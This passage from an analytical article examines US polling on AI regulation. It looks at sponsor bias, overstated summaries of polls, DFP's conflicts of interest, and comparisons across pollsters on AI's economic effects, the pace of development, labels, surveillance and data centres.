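A sponsor can also run a fair poll and release only the results that favor its position. Monmouth University Polling Institute's *Adventures in Campaign Message Polling, part 2* (2010) describes a campaign that released message-test results out of context. The Chamber got its SB 1047 poll into a Politico newsletter before it published the full results, so the first readers saw the opposition figure without the question that produced it. Disclosure was incomplete on both sides, since the text of Bold Decision's memo doesn't name the Chamber and the text of David Binder Research's memo doesn't name the Center for AI Safety.

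Some advocates are open about wanting a particular result. AIPI's *Poll*, a press release on its August survey, describes the institute's core mission as to show that the public has "valid concerns" about AI. It also says the field needs an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion".

But advocates do publish results that don't help their cause. DFP put voters' even split on AI features in its own headline. In December 2025, it found that 37% of voters expected AI to hurt the economy and 36% expected it to help, a result of little use to campaigners against the industry. DFP therefore does not suppress every unwelcome result, but these examples don't reveal how many polls it has kept private. AAPOR's disclosure rules don't reveal that either, because they apply only once a pollster releases results.

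### Claiming more than the results show

Rosenblatt wrote in a summary of the Chamber poll that likely voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hold back innovation and hurt jobs. None of the five questions in the memo measures that concern, but Bold Decision had raised it in the text that respondents read before answering. On the other side, AIPI's director called its August result an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill without the industry's amendments, but in AIPI's July poll, 38% of respondents were not sure how their legislators should vote on the bill.

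Summaries that cover many polls can have the same fault. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, collects about two dozen polls and concludes that voters in both parties overwhelmingly "support aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI".

The polls it lists strongly support the part about regulation. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In January 2025, AIPI found 73% support for requiring companies to get a government board's approval before releasing advanced models, which is aggressive regulation by most standards. Other results on the list are milder. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters told Fox News they favoured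 a careful approach, but they agreed little on who should regulate AI.

The listed polls offer much less evidence of support for prohibition. Only one concerns stopping AI development, and it comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In that October 2025 survey of US adults, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI, but only until it is proven safe. Asked about "expert-level AI", 40% wanted a halt until developers could show it was safe and controllable, and 17% thought nobody should ever develop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a later poll, likewise reports in its headline that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". Because Public Citizen's sentence joins regulation and prohibition with "or", broad support for rules can make prohibition seem more popular than it is.

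DFP's two results on the list do not support prohibition either. One is the large majority in favor of labels on AI-generated election content, a fairly light form of regulation. In the other, from February 2026, 46% of voters thought AI would probably hurt the economy and 28% thought it would help. Someone can expect AI to hurt the economy without wanting to ban it. Public Citizen reports DFP's numbers accurately but overstates the evidence in its headline claim, which also refers to polls from "the past decade" although the oldest one listed dates from December 2021. The same claim appeared at the top of an earlier, shorter version, Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, which the group used to oppose federal plans to override state AI laws.

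The journalist Eric Levitz criticised this habit among progressive strategists and commentators in *What the public really thinks about AI* (Vox, December 30, 2025), which also circulated as *The political backlash to AI is overstated*. Levitz accepted that Americans were anxious about AI and wanted more regulation, but thought some strategists were relying on a "skewed reading" of the polls when they urged Democrats to be "anti-AI" without reservations. One example was Josh Marshall's comment, in Talking Points Memo's *The Grand AI Disconnect*, that AI was only slightly more popular than child molesters. Marshall relied on a Pew result that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. In the same poll, only 35% expected a negative effect.

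Levitz counted everyone else as positive or neutral, though some of them were probably unsure. Newer polling is less favourable to AI than some of the article's other evidence. Levitz cited a Blue Rose Research poll in which 40% were optimistic and 36% pessimistic. In January 2026 the same firm asked 8,559 people about AI's long-term impact on society and found 18% optimistic and 39% pessimistic, though the two questions may have differed. Levitz also cited a December 2025 poll of 1,000 registered voters, from Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, in which 49% viewed AI favourably and 41% unfavourably. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites YouGov polling in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years.

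By November 2026, Roser (2026) could compare five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, and all five had more negative than positive answers. But Levitz's warning about how people read polls still holds. In the Pew survey that Roser includes, 52% were more concerned than excited and 37% chose the middle option. A campaigner who quotes only the 9% who were more excited leaves out that 37%.

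### DFP's own conflicts of interest

Neither Levitz nor the critics Lovely quotes on SB 1047 mention DFP's AI polls, but DFP has its own conflicts of interest. In its donation appeal, DFP promises unbiased work only on elections. Its polls on AI policy fit better under another of its aims, identifying "a winning progressive agenda". The best defence of polling by advocates is that they need accurate numbers to plan campaigns and avoid spending money on losing issues. That is a good reason to trust the polls they use internally, but a weaker reason to trust the ones they publish to persuade legislators.

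A more personal conflict led DFP's co-founder, Sean McElwee, to leave in late 2022. McElwee had bet on elections, including races that DFP was polling, and The Daily Beast's *FiveThirtyEight cuts ties with pollster over election betting* mentions a $20,000 bet on the 2020 presidential election. According to The New Republic's *Who Is Sean McElwee, the Progressive Buddy of Sam Bankman-Fried?*, he had also grown close to Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who hired DFP to run polls. FTX collapsed in November 2022.

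The Nation's *Sean McElwee's Betting Against Democracy* reports that McElwee lost his job after a staff revolt. It quotes the journalist Ben Terris, who blamed the bets, the link to Bankman-Fried, DFP's midterm polls, and the impression that a gambler might be tempted to adjust the numbers. FiveThirtyEight investigated the betting and banned any future polls by McElwee but kept accepting DFP's. The Daily Beast notes that there was no finding that McElwee had manipulated data. By November 2023, McElwee had returned to advise on Blueprint, another polling project, according to The American Prospect (2023).

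McElwee left before DFP's first AI poll, so these bets cannot have affected its results on AI. Still, even full disclosure of sponsors and questions would not have shown outsiders that a pollster's director was betting on the races it polled.

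## Do other pollsters find the same support for regulating AI?

When other pollsters ask questions close to DFP's, they usually get similar results. The results differ more when the question changes, for example by naming a cost of regulation or offering a milder option.

Most of the comparison polls come from news organisations and universities. YouGov surveys adult citizens for The Economist (YouGov 2026). The Associated Press and NORC fund their joint polling centre (AP-NORC 2026). Fox News has a Democratic and a Republican firm run its polls together, and the sample for Fox News (2026) was drawn at random from a national voter file. The Annenberg Public Policy Center and Quinnipiac University publish surveys in their own names, though Annenberg hires the research company SSRS to do the interviews.

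These sponsors want attention for their work, but they are not campaigning for an AI law. Knowing which firm did the interviews does little to show whether a poll is neutral, because YouGov and Gallup also work for clients with a cause, and clients usually have a say in the questions.

### AI and the economy

In February 2026, DFP asked likely voters whether AI would hurt or help the economy. YouGov (2026) asked about AI's overall effect on the economy that month, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about its impact over ten years. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News question on whether AI helps or hurts.

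| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Population and method | Negative | Positive | Middle option | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFP | February | Likely voters, opt-in web panel | 46% | 28% | – | −18 |
| YouGov, for The Economist | February 13–16 | Adult citizens, opt-in web panel | 45% | 16% | 24% "equally positive and negative" | −29 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20 | Adults, probability panel | 38% | 19% | 26% equally positive and negative | −19 |
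| Balara, for Fox News | Published April 23 | Registered voters, voter file | 42% | 27% | 30% no difference | −15 |

DFP's net result falls between Annenberg's and Fox News's, although the three organisations recruited their respondents in quite different ways. The comparison shows no sign that DFP's web panel or its politics made voters look more pessimistic than they were.

The share of optimists varies more. It was 27% and 28% in the two polls that asked voters about helping and hurting, and 16% and 19% in the two that asked adults about positive and negative effects. Both the wording and the population differed, so either could explain the gap.

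DFP's results differ more from each other than from those of other pollsters. In December 2025, voters split almost evenly, with 37% expecting harm, but the net result fell by 17 points over about the next two months. For two samples of DFP's usual size, the simple margin of error on such a change is about ±7 points. YouGov asked its own question in September 2025 and February 2026 and found no significant change.

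*Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI than other threats*, from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that about a third of Americans expected AI to hurt the economy in 2025. That is close to DFP's December figure, so opinion may really have become more negative over the winter. A change in the wording or order of DFP's questions could also explain much of the drop. The two DFP results are best cited together.

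Poll results can depend more on what respondents are asked to judge than on who runs the poll. In the Fox News poll, voters thought by 56% to 21% that AI hurt job creation, a net result 20 points worse than for the economy. Yet in Echelon Insights' *March 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026), voters thought by 39% to 36% that AI would be helpful "on balance for humanity". In an October survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the research firm CivicScience, people expected AI to make the economy grow without adding jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). Someone with that view could reasonably give either answer to DFP's question.

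Pollsters' results agree much more closely on jobs. In YouGov's February poll, only 7% expected AI to increase the number of jobs, as did 7% in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The figure was 6% in a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, described in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

### Is AI moving too fast?

In March 2023, 56% of DFP's respondents wanted the US to slow AI progress even if that meant some loss of growth and competitiveness. Pollsters have recently asked an easier question, whether AI is moving too fast. Blue Rose Research asked it in March 2026, YouGov in May, and AP-NORC in September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents the AP-NORC survey.

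| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Population and method | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | March | 6,594 people, online web panels | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| YouGov, for The Economist | May 9–11 | Adult citizens, opt-in web panel | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults, probability panel | 64% | About 25% | 8% | – |

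Much of the gap between 57% and 71% probably comes from the "not sure" option. YouGov's three answers already add up to 100%, while leaving out the undecided 15% raises Blue Rose's figure to 67%, close to both of the others. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* also reports about 60% among registered voters. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports the lowest figure, from a September poll in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

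*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls Blue Rose's March report "a Democratic Party messaging document". ITIF mainly objects to how Blue Rose designed its questions. That is a good reason to be cautious about the report's message tests, but the question about pace is plainly worded, and its result shows no more hostility to AI than other pollsters' results do.

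None of these polls can confirm DFP's 56%, because a person can think AI is moving too fast and still not want the US to slow down while other countries carry on. Opinion has also changed since 2023. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* gives two results from Ipsos, which asked whether the government should act to prevent job losses from AI. In April 2023, 43% agreed and 42% disagreed. By late January 2026, 72% agreed and 18% disagreed. Support for slowing AI may have risen just as sharply, so a new poll that matched DFP's old figure could do so by coincidence. Polls from spring 2023 are a better check, and they put support for a six-month pause between 51% and 69%.

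### Is the government doing enough?

Most of DFP's questions about regulation concern particular proposals. Annenberg and Quinnipiac ask more generally whether the government is doing enough, without describing a danger or a bill. Both asked about AI's effects earlier in their surveys, which may have brought some worries to mind.

In Annenberg's spring survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 68% answered "too little" in June and July, a change small enough to be due to chance. In Quinnipiac's phone poll of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, 2026, 74% said the government was not doing enough, up from 69% in April 2025. Quinnipiac offered only "enough" or "not enough" as answers, which may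 have raised its figure a little.

Most Republicans share this view, though the majority is smaller than among Democrats. In Annenberg's two surveys, 53% and then 58% of Republicans answered "too little", compared with 77% and then 80% of Democrats. Quinnipiac found that 59% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats thought the government was not doing enough. Rasmussen Reports, whose polls often lean Republican, also found in September 2026 that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*).

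Even people who are optimistic about AI rarely want less regulation. Annenberg's spring sample included 84 people who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country. Of these, 43% thought the government had done too little, 53% about the right amount and only 4% too much. The margin of error for such a small group is about ±11 points, but even an error that large would leave only a small minority answering "too much".

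People in DFP's samples may use more technology than other voters, which could skew its results. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. The gap remained when Annenberg accounted for age, education, party and other characteristics. A web panel with too many AI users would therefore tend to make voters look more optimistic about AI than they are, even after ordinary weighting. The effect on questions about regulation is probably smaller. *Proceed with Caution*, a memo by the centre-left think tank Third Way on its own poll, concludes that familiarity with AI reduces fear but not demand for regulation.

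Support for more regulation in general is weak evidence of which law people want or who they think should pass it. When Annenberg asked who should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure.

### Labels, weapons and surveillance

A Quinnipiac poll closely matches DFP's finding of 83% support and 10% opposition for mandatory labels on AI-generated election content. Quinnipiac asked how the federal government should handle AI-generated images or audio in political ads, and 45% chose disclosure, 38% a complete ban, and 11% no regulation. In total, 83% wanted at least disclosure. That share was 83% among Republicans and 86% among both Democrats and independents.

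The two questions were asked two years apart, and DFP's covered a wider range of content than political ads. Still, Quinnipiac, a university with no stake in a labelling bill, reached the same total by phone that DFP had reached online. Quinnipiac also offered a ban as an option and found that many people want more than a label, so DFP's 83% is best read as support for at least a label.

DFP and Quinnipiac also polled on military and security uses of AI within two weeks of each other. Data for Progress (2026) interviewed 1,251 likely voters from March 6 to 8, and Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, published the tables.

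| Use of AI | DFP: let the government compel companies to give unrestricted access | Quinnipiac University: let the military use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Military operations: 39% agree, 53% disagree | Selecting targets: 36% support, 51% oppose |
| Surveillance | Analysing citizens' personal data: 29% agree, 66% disagree | Surveillance for security purposes: 45% support, 44% oppose |

DFP and Quinnipiac got almost the same results on weapons, but their net results on surveillance differ by 38 points. DFP's introduction was fairly balanced, giving both the government's reason for wanting access and the companies' objection, but it also listed location tracking, web browsing and phone records. Quinnipiac mentioned only "security purposes", so its respondents may have pictured surveillance of foreign enemies. Both results are believable answers to the questions asked, and a campaigner on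 either side could cite the one that supports their position as "public opinion on AI surveillance".

### Rules that cost something

When Gallup asked in 2025 about having rules for AI even if they meant slower development, respondents favored them by 80% to 9%, according to *What the public really thinks about AI*.

Mentioning a different drawback of regulation, that China might take the lead in AI, had a larger effect. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters on March 9 and 10 whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might let countries like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43% and strict regulation for 33%, while 23% were not sure. That is a lead of 10 points for regulation, compared with 71 in Gallup's poll. Gallup's question did not call the rules "strict", so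 the mention of China may not account for the whole difference.

Counterarguments seem to reduce support less for moderate proposals, as the University of Maryland surveys showed. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a much larger study, which also presented arguments for and against each policy. CSAIP, which studies how to spread the economic gains from AI, worked with Blue Rose to test 79 economic policies, including taxes on AI, wage insurance and a national wealth fund. CSAIP sees no consensus on what an AI economy needs, and warns that some policies big enough for the problem "face an uphill battle" with the public. Support for safety rules therefore does not necessarily extend to taxing or redistributing AI profits.

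Two other polls found more support for regulating data centres than for limiting or stopping their construction. In December 2025, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, tested several positions on building more data centres. Net support was +44 for a position that protected consumers from high costs and environmental damage, but only +4 for one that would slow or stop construction. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, surveyed 2,202 registered voters from July 17 to 19, 2026. It found that 42% wanted data centres to follow stronger rules and disclose their energy use, 29% wanted communities to limit construction, and 14% simply wanted communities to support it.

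Both sponsors favour regulation, so they had an interest in making the middle position attractive. Pollsters who ask only whether people support or oppose a data centre nearby find much more resistance. Quinnipiac's respondents opposed one by 65% to 24%, and in Annenberg's surveys opposition rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer. YouGov (2026) found 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats opposed. Many of these people would presumably accept a data centre with conditions. But Navigator ran its test before most of this rise, so slowing or stopping construction might get more support today.

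Pollsters have also asked whether people would support data centres that raised their energy bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Pollsters seldom ask how much people would pay for stricter AI regulation. The California Chamber of Commerce came close with a question worded against SB 1047, and more respondents opposed the bill than supported it.

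Different pollsters using different wordings consistently find that most Americans want the government to do more about AI, and that most want it to restrict or label AI-generated political content. In nearly every poll, a majority also thinks AI is moving too fast. Support for slowing it down depends more on the tradeoff presented, and regulation keeps only a modest lead when the tradeoff is losing ground to China. Evidence of support for stopping AI or its infrastructure outright is weaker still, apart from opposition to data centres near people's homes.

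### How much voters care, and whom they trust

In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, about eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, but the pollster had brought up the subject. *What the public really thinks about AI* cites a December 2025 AP-NORC poll in which only 3% named technology or AI as a priority, and a Navigator poll in which 7% put AI among their five most important issues. These figures are consistent with Blue Rose's ranking of issues, where AI is low but rising. Because of that rise, they are probably too low for late 2026, but they still suggest that many people who favour a rule would not change their vote over it.

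Voters who want AI regulated also doubt the people who would write the rules. Fox News found little confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. In AP-NORC's September poll, 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI. On the same issue, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. Rasmussen reported a significant Democratic advantage on AI that month. The answer options could explain the difference, since people who distrust both parties may still pick one if a pollster gives them no other choice.

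Naming politicians can also divide people who otherwise agree. Annenberg's spring survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump at regulating AI, and 73% of Democrats said "better" while 68% of Republicans said "worse". Yet majorities of both parties in the same survey thought the government had done too little. If voters come to associate an AI bill with one party, it could lose much of the support that regulation has when no party is named.
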